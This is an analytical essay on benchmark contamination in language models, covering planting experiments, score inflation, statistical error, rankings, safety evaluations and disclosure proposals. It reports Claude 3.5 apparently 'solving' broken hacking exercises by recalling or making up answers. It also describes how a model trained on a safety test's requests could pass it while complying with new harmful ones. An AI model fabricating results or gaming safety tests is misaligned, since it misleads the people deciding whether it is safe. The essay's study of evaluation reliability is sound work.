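| Training text | Share taken up by 10 copies | Share taken up by 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 billion tokens (34-million-parameter model, one Chinchilla) | 2% | 21% |
| 6.9 billion tokens (344-million-parameter model, one Chinchilla) | 0.2% | 2% |
| 15 trillion tokens (Llama 3) | 0.0001% | 0.001% |

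Meta would have had to include more than 200,000 copies of MATH in Llama 3's training data for the benchmark to make up 2% of it. But 100 copies might still raise the score, because a model with a thousand times as many parameters can memorize text that makes up a smaller share of its training data.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested dilution directly by planting the same texts, including questions from several benchmarks, in training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The planted text made up 0.08% of the smaller set and 0.016% of the larger one. For the same number of copies, an 8-billion-parameter model memorized less from the larger set on nearly every task. With the smaller set, which is less than the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data for a model of that size, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on HellaSwag, PIQA and a trivia test.

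The effect also depends on when in training the copies appear, even if the dose stays the same. When Wei and colleagues inserted all the copies in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. When they inserted them all in the last quarter, it memorized more than when they spread the copies evenly. Bordt and colleagues also found the smallest gain for questions that came early, but they found the largest for evenly spread questions, not late ones.

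In Bordt and colleagues' results, the smallest model gained 14.7 points from 12 copies after one Chinchilla of training text and 18 points after two, even though doubling the text halved the copies' share of it. The difference is small enough that it may be due to chance.

### Translation

In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) studied machine translation, where there is usually more than one right answer. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens and added 1, 10 or 100 copies of a translation test to the training data. They measured the results in BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording matches a reference translation. BLEU points aren't comparable with percentage points of accuracy.

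When the training data contained both the original sentences and their translations, scores rose by up to 9 BLEU points for the smaller model and up to 30 for the larger one. Little of this gain reflected better translation, since the improvement was up to 26 points smaller on a similar test from the following year that neither model had seen.

The larger model's scores rose about 2.5 times as much as the smaller model's on average. The difference isn't due to size alone, because 325 billion tokens is about 16 Chinchillas for the smaller model and only two for the larger. The comparison is still realistic, since developers often train several sizes of model on the same data. The smaller model's scores also rose, so training for 16 Chinchillas doesn't guarantee that a model forgets.

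Timing mattered here too. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 100 copies of the German-to-English test early in training, its score rose to around 70, then fell to around 40 over the next 100,000 steps. Late copies caused a smaller jump but a larger final gain. Copies spread evenly from 30% to 90% of the way through training had the largest effect.

Seeing only the original sentences, or only the translations, made little consistent difference. Matching rules that ignore the answer can therefore mark a question as contaminated when seeing it probably added almost nothing to the score. But a memorized answer can sometimes help by itself. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues studied Bloomz, a model trained on the translation benchmark FLORES. Its scores were also inflated on language pairs it hadn't seen together, because it had memorized the target sentences.

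A model also needs some basic ability before it can benefit. Kocyigit and colleagues planted tests in Wolof, Yoruba and Acehnese, languages they had excluded from the rest of the training data. Even with 100 copies, scores stayed below 2 BLEU points. But the models gained more when translating out of English than into it, even though they were worse at translating out of English. Exposure seems to help most when a model has some ability but plenty of room to improve.

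### The same rate with different inflation

A contamination rate leaves out how often each question appears in the training data. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's questions are contaminated. Using exposure gains from the multiple-choice experiments, and assuming that seeing one question doesn't help with the others, the inflation would be:

| Model and training, with copies spread throughout | Copies of each question | Exposure gain (points) | Inflation (points) |
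|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters, 15 Chinchillas | 12 | none detected | about 0 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, 7 Chinchillas | 4 | about 1 | 0.3 |
| 774 million parameters, 1 Chinchilla | 4 | 15.6 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, 7 Chinchillas | 144 | 19 | 5.7 |
| 124 million parameters, 1 Chinchilla | 144 | 54.2 | 16.3 |

If the tolerable error is one point, the model in the first row could have seen the whole benchmark, while the one in the last row could have seen only 1.8% of it. The difference between models is even larger in the MATH experiment. A model trained on one copy of the test and a model trained on 1,000 copies both have a contamination rate of 100%, but the first scores close to zero, as it would have without seeing the test, while nearly all of the second one's score comes from contamination.

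The format of the copies can also matter. Wei and colleagues planted questions from WinoGrande, a test of common sense, in multiple-choice form and then asked the model to fill in the blank instead. The more copies it had seen, the worse it did. In another experiment, they planted reworded versions of MMLU questions, and the model couldn't answer the originals. A search for reworded questions would count these questions as contaminated even though the reworded copies didn't raise the score.

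A developer that searches its training data for benchmark questions could report how many copies of each question it found, along with the contamination rate, the model's size and how long it trained. This would take little extra work and would give readers some idea of whether a contamination rate of 30% is likely to have added a fraction of a point to the score or more than ten points.

### Fine-tuning and larger models

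Most of these experiments stop at the end of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. The models that people use also go through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which can bring back an effect of contamination that seemed to have disappeared.

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, trained four small models on a further 25 billion tokens, inserting five copies of GSM8K and MBPP early in that stage. By the end of it, the contaminated models scored hardly any better than clean ones. The researchers then trained both groups on the benchmarks' legitimate practice questions, and the contaminated models again scored higher, in most cases by 2 to 4 points.

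Chance alone could produce a gap of 3 or 4 points between two models on a test the size of GSM8K, so the gap's recurrence in nearly every case is better evidence than any single result. After ordinary fine-tuning, the advantage appeared only on the contaminated tests. After reinforcement learning, a smaller advantage also appeared on two other tests, which Kocyigit and Yildirim take as a sign that the model had learned something more general. That interpretation is open to doubt for mathematics, because the other mathematics test, GSM-Plus, consists of altered GSM8K questions.

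Fine-tuning doesn't always restore the effect of earlier exposure to test questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's practice problems, loss on the test problems fell for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of them and rose for those that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models seem to have forgotten some of the solutions they had memorized. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier result, because Schaeffer and colleagues used much smaller models, contaminated them far more heavily, and measured loss instead of accuracy.

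If the test questions themselves turn up in the fine-tuning data, the model has little training left in which to forget them. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of French and English models, reports that adding complete test sets late in training substantially affected the final scores. It calls such heavy leaks unlikely in pre-training data, but they do happen later, as when about half of ZebraLogic got into Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The finding that models forget 144 copies doesn't show that a leak like that is harmless.

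These experiments also used models much smaller than today's best. The largest had 8 billion parameters, and the clearest evidence of complete forgetting comes from one with 124 million. Bigger models memorize from fewer copies, but they usually train on far more text, and nobody has measured the net effect at that scale. Most of the experiments planted exact copies of questions, so they provide less evidence about reworded ones.

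A developer could avoid the size problem by measuring the exposure gain in its own model. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) suggests planting some test questions in the training data, using them to learn how memorization affects the model's answers, and correcting the score for accidental contamination. The paper tests this on the Hubble models, with about 4,000 questions for calibration and simulated tests in which 30% of the questions are contaminated. The developer would have to give up the planted questions, and the correction would be reliable only if they resembled the accidental leaks in number of copies, timing and wording.

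## How much error the use of a score can bear, and who decides

A developer that knows its contamination rate and exposure gain can calculate how much a score is inflated, but whether the score is still usable depends on how much error its intended use can tolerate. Two points of inflation wouldn't matter to a teacher who wants to know whether a model can handle university science, but they could mislead a company choosing between two models whose scores are a point apart.

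### Ranking models

Developers often compare their best models on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Each question is worth about half a point, so luck has a large effect.

How large depends on what the score is supposed to measure. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on these particular questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions, and most people who quote a score care about that. For a score of 92%, the usual standard error of generalized accuracy is:

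√(0.92 × 0.08 / 198) ≈ 1.9 points

The 95% margin of error is therefore almost 4 points either way.

Comparing two models on the same questions is somewhat more precise, because only the questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the comparison. Suppose one model gets 186 GPQA Diamond questions right (94%) and another gets 180 (91%), with 10 questions solved only by the first and 4 only by the second. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 18% of the time by chance. A 3-point lead is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, even if neither has seen the questions before.

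More testing reduces this kind of noise, but it doesn't reduce the error from contamination. Running the benchmark repeatedly averages out a model's inconsistency on each question, and adding questions makes the score depend less on which ones happen to be included. But if 10% of the questions are contaminated, the inflation is the same on average whether there are 200 questions or 20,000. The larger benchmark only narrows the margin of error around the inflated score. The table shows how often a 95% margin of error around a score of about 92% would include the model's true accuracy.

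| Number of questions | Standard error (points) | No inflation | 1 point of inflation | 2 points of inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 (GPQA Diamond) | 1.9 | 95% | 92% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 95% | 79% | 36% |
| 14,042 (MMLU) | 0.2 | 95% | under 1% | practically never |

Inflating a score by one point barely matters on GPQA Diamond, where scores are already very imprecise, but on MMLU it makes the stated margin of error almost useless.

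A ranking has one advantage, which is that some of the inflation can cancel out:

published lead = true lead + leader's inflation − rival's inflation

If contamination adds 5 points to both scores, the lead doesn't change. But in the GPQA Diamond example, just six extra correct answers would add 3 points to the leader's score, which could account for the whole lead if the rival's score gained nothing. There is little reason to expect contamination to raise both scores equally. In the planting experiments, 144 copies of a question added between 0 and 54 points, depending on the model and when it saw them.

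### Whether rankings survive

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, thinks benchmarks are mainly useful for the rankings they produce. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he argues that rankings stay surprisingly consistent from one dataset to another, while absolute scores don't.

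His evidence comes from image recognition. Models ranked in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, as on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers then built ImageNot, which matches ImageNet in size but uses noisy images from the web and is otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained the main model designs from the ImageNet era on it from scratch and got the same ranking. Koyejo's essay on what benchmarks are for, *Compass and certificate*, cites a similar result from 2019, in which accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on a new ImageNet test set but the order of the models hardly changed.

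These results don't show that rankings survive contamination. As Hardt himself points out, the image models were trained on the same data, whereas each language model developer chooses its own. A worse model may rank higher because its training data contained more material resembling the test, and outsiders can't see or control how much. Koyejo likewise warns that the ImageNet result doesn't extend to contamination.

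Rankings of language models also seem less stable to begin with. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (ghzhang233, 2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found an average Kendall's τ of 0.52. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, 0.52 means that two benchmarks put roughly one pair in four in opposite orders. Unequal preparation and real differences in what the benchmarks test could each explain some of this.

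Hardt's remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same practice material just before the test, so they are all equally prepared. This should help when one model has merely seen more questions of the same type, but it looks less useful against leaked test questions. Kocyigit and Yildirim fine-tuned contaminated and clean models on the same practice questions, and the contaminated models' advantage came back. The remedy also requires permission to fine-tune the model, and it produces a score for a fine-tuned version that nobody uses.

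### Claims about ability

Koyejo compares a benchmark used to rank models to a compass, and one used to establish a model's level of ability to a certificate. With a certificate, there is no rival whose inflated score might offset the model's own inflation, so every point of inflation matters.

If the claim involves a pass mark, the tolerable error is the distance between the score and the mark. Suppose a hospital will consider only models that score at least 90% on a medical test. A model that scores 92% would still pass without contamination if its score was inflated by no more than 2 points, and one that scores 97% would still pass if the inflation was no more than 7. If the exposure gain is 20 points, up to 10% of the test could be contaminated for the first model and up to 35% for the second. A model that scores 88% fails however contaminated the test was, provided that contamination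 didn't lower its score. A universal limit of 2% contamination would exclude results that the hospital could safely use.

Most absolute claims have no pass mark. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director never decided what score would justify this, so we can't say how much inflation the decision could bear.

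Sometimes the error is so large that the exact tolerance doesn't matter. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* recounts that OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces and said there was no contamination. An outsider then found that GPT-4 solved all 10 of the pre-2021 problems he tried and none of the more recent ones. Newer problems could be harder, and the sample was tiny, but a drop from 100% to 0% is hard to explain that way. Nobody could reasonably have used the original result to predict how GPT-4 would do on new problems.

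In less extreme cases, contamination may not be the biggest worry. Models scored more than 11 points lower on the fresh ImageNet test just because the new images were somewhat harder, with no suspicion that answers had leaked. Someone who needs to know how a model will do at a particular job should worry at least as much about whether the benchmark resembles that job.

### Safety decisions

For safety tests, the direction of the error matters as well as its size.

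Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and developers use the results to decide how tightly to restrict a model. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that scores above 50% on a hacking test. A contaminated model whose true score is 45% might get 52%, and the developer would add safeguards the model didn't need. That costs money and annoys customers, but it doesn't lead the developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards.

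A possible example comes from Capture The Flag exercises, where the solver has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* notes that Anthropic had announced a breakthrough on these exercises, and that the research group Transluce found Claude 3.5 "solving" broken ones by recalling or making up the answer. The paper attributes much of the breakthrough to overlap, but its evidence doesn't establish this, because a few recalled answers don't show how much of the improvement was real. If the score was inflated, though, it made the model look more dangerous than it was.

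Inflation doesn't always err on the side of caution, though. Developers also compare a new model with one they have already released. Suppose the old model's true score was 40%, but contamination raised it to 50%. The new model, trained on cleaner data, scores 52% with no inflation. It appears to be only 2 points better than a model that has caused no trouble, when the real increase is 12 points. A developer could also explain away a worrying score as contamination. But it may be just as bad for a model to remember dangerous knowledge as to work it out, since someone attacking a system can use the method either way.

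Inflation is more dangerous on tests of safe behaviour, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model trained on the test's requests might refuse those and comply with others. These scores are usually close to 100%, so a small inflation can hide a large relative error in how often the model complies. If a model refuses 99.5% of the requests in a contaminated test but would refuse only 98.5% of new ones, the score is inflated by just one point, but the model complies with 15 harmful requests per thousand instead of 5. An error of that size could easily change a decision to release the model, whereas a one-point error on MMLU would rarely change anyone's mind about what a model can do.

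### Research findings

Researchers use benchmarks to find out whether a training method works, usually by testing the same model on the same questions before and after training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where contamination apparently didn't cancel out between the two scores.

Several teams had reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, even when the rewards were random or wrong. With random rewards, chance decides whether an answer counts as correct, so the model shouldn't learn any mathematics. Yet Qwen2.5 scored higher on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The same training had little effect on Meta's Llama 3.1 or made it worse.

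Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Either Qwen2.5 was so good at mathematics that almost any training brought out its ability, or the test was in its earlier training data. To check for the second, they gave each model the first 60% of a problem and had it continue the text.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: rest of the problem reproduced exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
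| MATH-500: correct answer given | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025): rest reproduced exactly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025): correct answer given | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Given only 40% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5 completed 39.2% of the problems exactly. LiveMathBench's problems came out after Qwen2.5, so the model couldn't have trained on them. The contrast between its results on the two benchmarks is very strong evidence that it had trained on much of MATH-500.

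Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems at random and repeated the training on those. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5's performance, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it.

They also suggest a mechanism. The training method limits how far an update can push the probability of each token, in their example to 20% either way. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move only between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1, so the limit doesn't restrict increases. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model was already confident about, including memorized answers.

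The evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen the test is stronger than the evidence that contamination explains its whole gain on MATH-500. Long arithmetic expressions are very different from competition problems, and Wu and colleagues also had to use a different reward for them, which gave partial credit for close answers. In addition, the model did worse on MATH-500 when its prompts followed the standard chat format, and much of the apparent improvement only brought it back to what it could already score without that format.

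Still, a before-and-after comparison can tolerate inflation in both scores, as long as the inflation changes by less than the improvement the researchers claim. Training can change how much a model recalls as well as how well it reasons. If inflation stays at 10 points, the finding might hold, but if it rises from 2 points to 6, the model could appear to improve by 4 points without reasoning any better. Wu and colleagues advise researchers to use uncontaminated tests and, where possible, more than one family of models. Adding a second family takes little extra work, and the results on Llama alone would have raised doubts about random rewards.

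### Why nobody has set a number

No single limit on contamination would be right for all of these uses. Someone could set a separate limit for each use, but nobody has. One reason is that, for most models, only the developer has the training data needed to apply a limit, and developers benefit from high scores.

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* found that 9 of 30 developers had published enough to judge the overlap for models with results released before September 2024. Three of the nine did so only after the researchers contacted them. The standard was low, because a developer could pass with any reasonably specific figures and a clear description of the method, however poor the method was. Angulo and colleagues' 2026 review covers more than developers' reports, but only 21% of its documents mentioned the problem at all, which gives no sign of much improvement.

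The same researchers tried to get developers to calculate overlap in the same way, with shared benchmarks and software. A common limit would mean little if developers measured overlap differently. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but the effort stalled because developers had no incentive to be more open. A developer that reports 20% overlap invites doubts about its score, which a rival can avoid by reporting nothing.

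Some developers now add warnings. Ganhotra points to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company disclosed in a footnote that memorization checks had flagged some of the problems in three versions of SWE-bench. Anthropic still published the scores. He also notes that developers increasingly report results on their own secret tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one called Expert-SWE, against 68.5% for its predecessor, without saying what was in the test or how anyone had checked it. Secrecy may well keep the questions out of other companies' training data, but outsiders cannot tell whether the 4.6-point improvement is real.

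### Official guidance

Governments could set a limit without waiting for developers to agree. So far, official guidance deals with contamination mainly through general advice and private tests.

NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests in January 2026. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, calls the practices preliminary and their adoption voluntary, so a limit in the guide wouldn't bind anyone. In *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025), the hosting company Hugging Face had urged NIST to address contamination.

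More specific advice came in July 2026 from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the NIST draft and is for outside evaluators. It advises them to consider the risk of contamination when they choose a benchmark and adds that keeping the questions or answers private reduces the risk, but it sets no maximum contamination rate. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, where a limit would belong, or tests of how models tend to behave, where inflated scores can be most dangerous.

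The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further in principle, because its safety chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the Network's document. A badly contaminated score lacks external validity, which means that results hold outside the test. But a developer and a regulator could both accept the requirement and still disagree about whether 3 points of inflation breaches it.

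In July 2026, NIST (2026) also announced a testing programme that tries to avoid the problem altogether. Organisations supply data that nobody else can see, developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them in a closed environment. The first three tasks are image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. If the programme grows, it could give buyers and regulators scores that don't depend on a developer's account of its own training data. It won't help them judge the public benchmark scores that developers already advertise, or models whose developers don't volunteer.

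Regulators also have good reason to be wary of a fixed number because, as Koyejo points out, companies optimise against whatever bar a rule contains. But regulators need better evidence than most users of benchmarks. A company that misreads its own test during development wastes some training time, and one that buys the wrong model can usually find out in a trial. A regulator often has to decide before the public has used the system, and the people harmed by a mistake had no say in the test.

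### Disclosure instead of a cut-off

Several recent proposals ask for more information about a score and leave the verdict to whoever uses it.

*Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks by 29 experts, includes a checklist for benchmark creators. Its recommendations on contamination are to build in tests for it, hold back some questions for later use, and check whether the source material already appears in common training data. Creators who skip an item should explain why in an appendix. The checklist doesn't set a test result that would invalidate a score. The review also found that only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without those, a reader can't tell whether a 2-point inflation is large or small compared with chance variation.

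*EvalSafetyGap* focuses on the contamination check itself. A useful audit would report what kind of contamination the auditors looked for, what access they had, which data they used to calibrate the detector, how often it raises false alarms, and how much time passed between the benchmark's release and the end of the model's training. These details are easy to publish, and a contamination rate is hard to interpret without them.

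Ganhotra's proposal, from November 2026, is the broadest. He wants "no leaderboard without an audit trail", a record that accompanies the score wherever it appears. The record would describe how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, any steps taken to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the record would include a second score for that part. Companies' secret benchmarks would have to meet the same standard.

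An audit trail with verdicts on individual problems would have let outsiders judge both OpenAI's decision to drop SWE-bench Verified and Anthropic's decision to keep it.

In most cases, the audit trail still has to come from the developer, which has a score to promote. The second score has the usual weakness of clean subsets, which is that the cleaner problems may be easier or harder than the others. The engineering director with the sales presentation would still have to decide how much inflation the plan could tolerate, but the director knows what the model is for and what the consequences of a mistake would be. A developer is not in a good position to make that decision about whether its own model is safe to release, because much of the harm from an inflated score would fall on other people.
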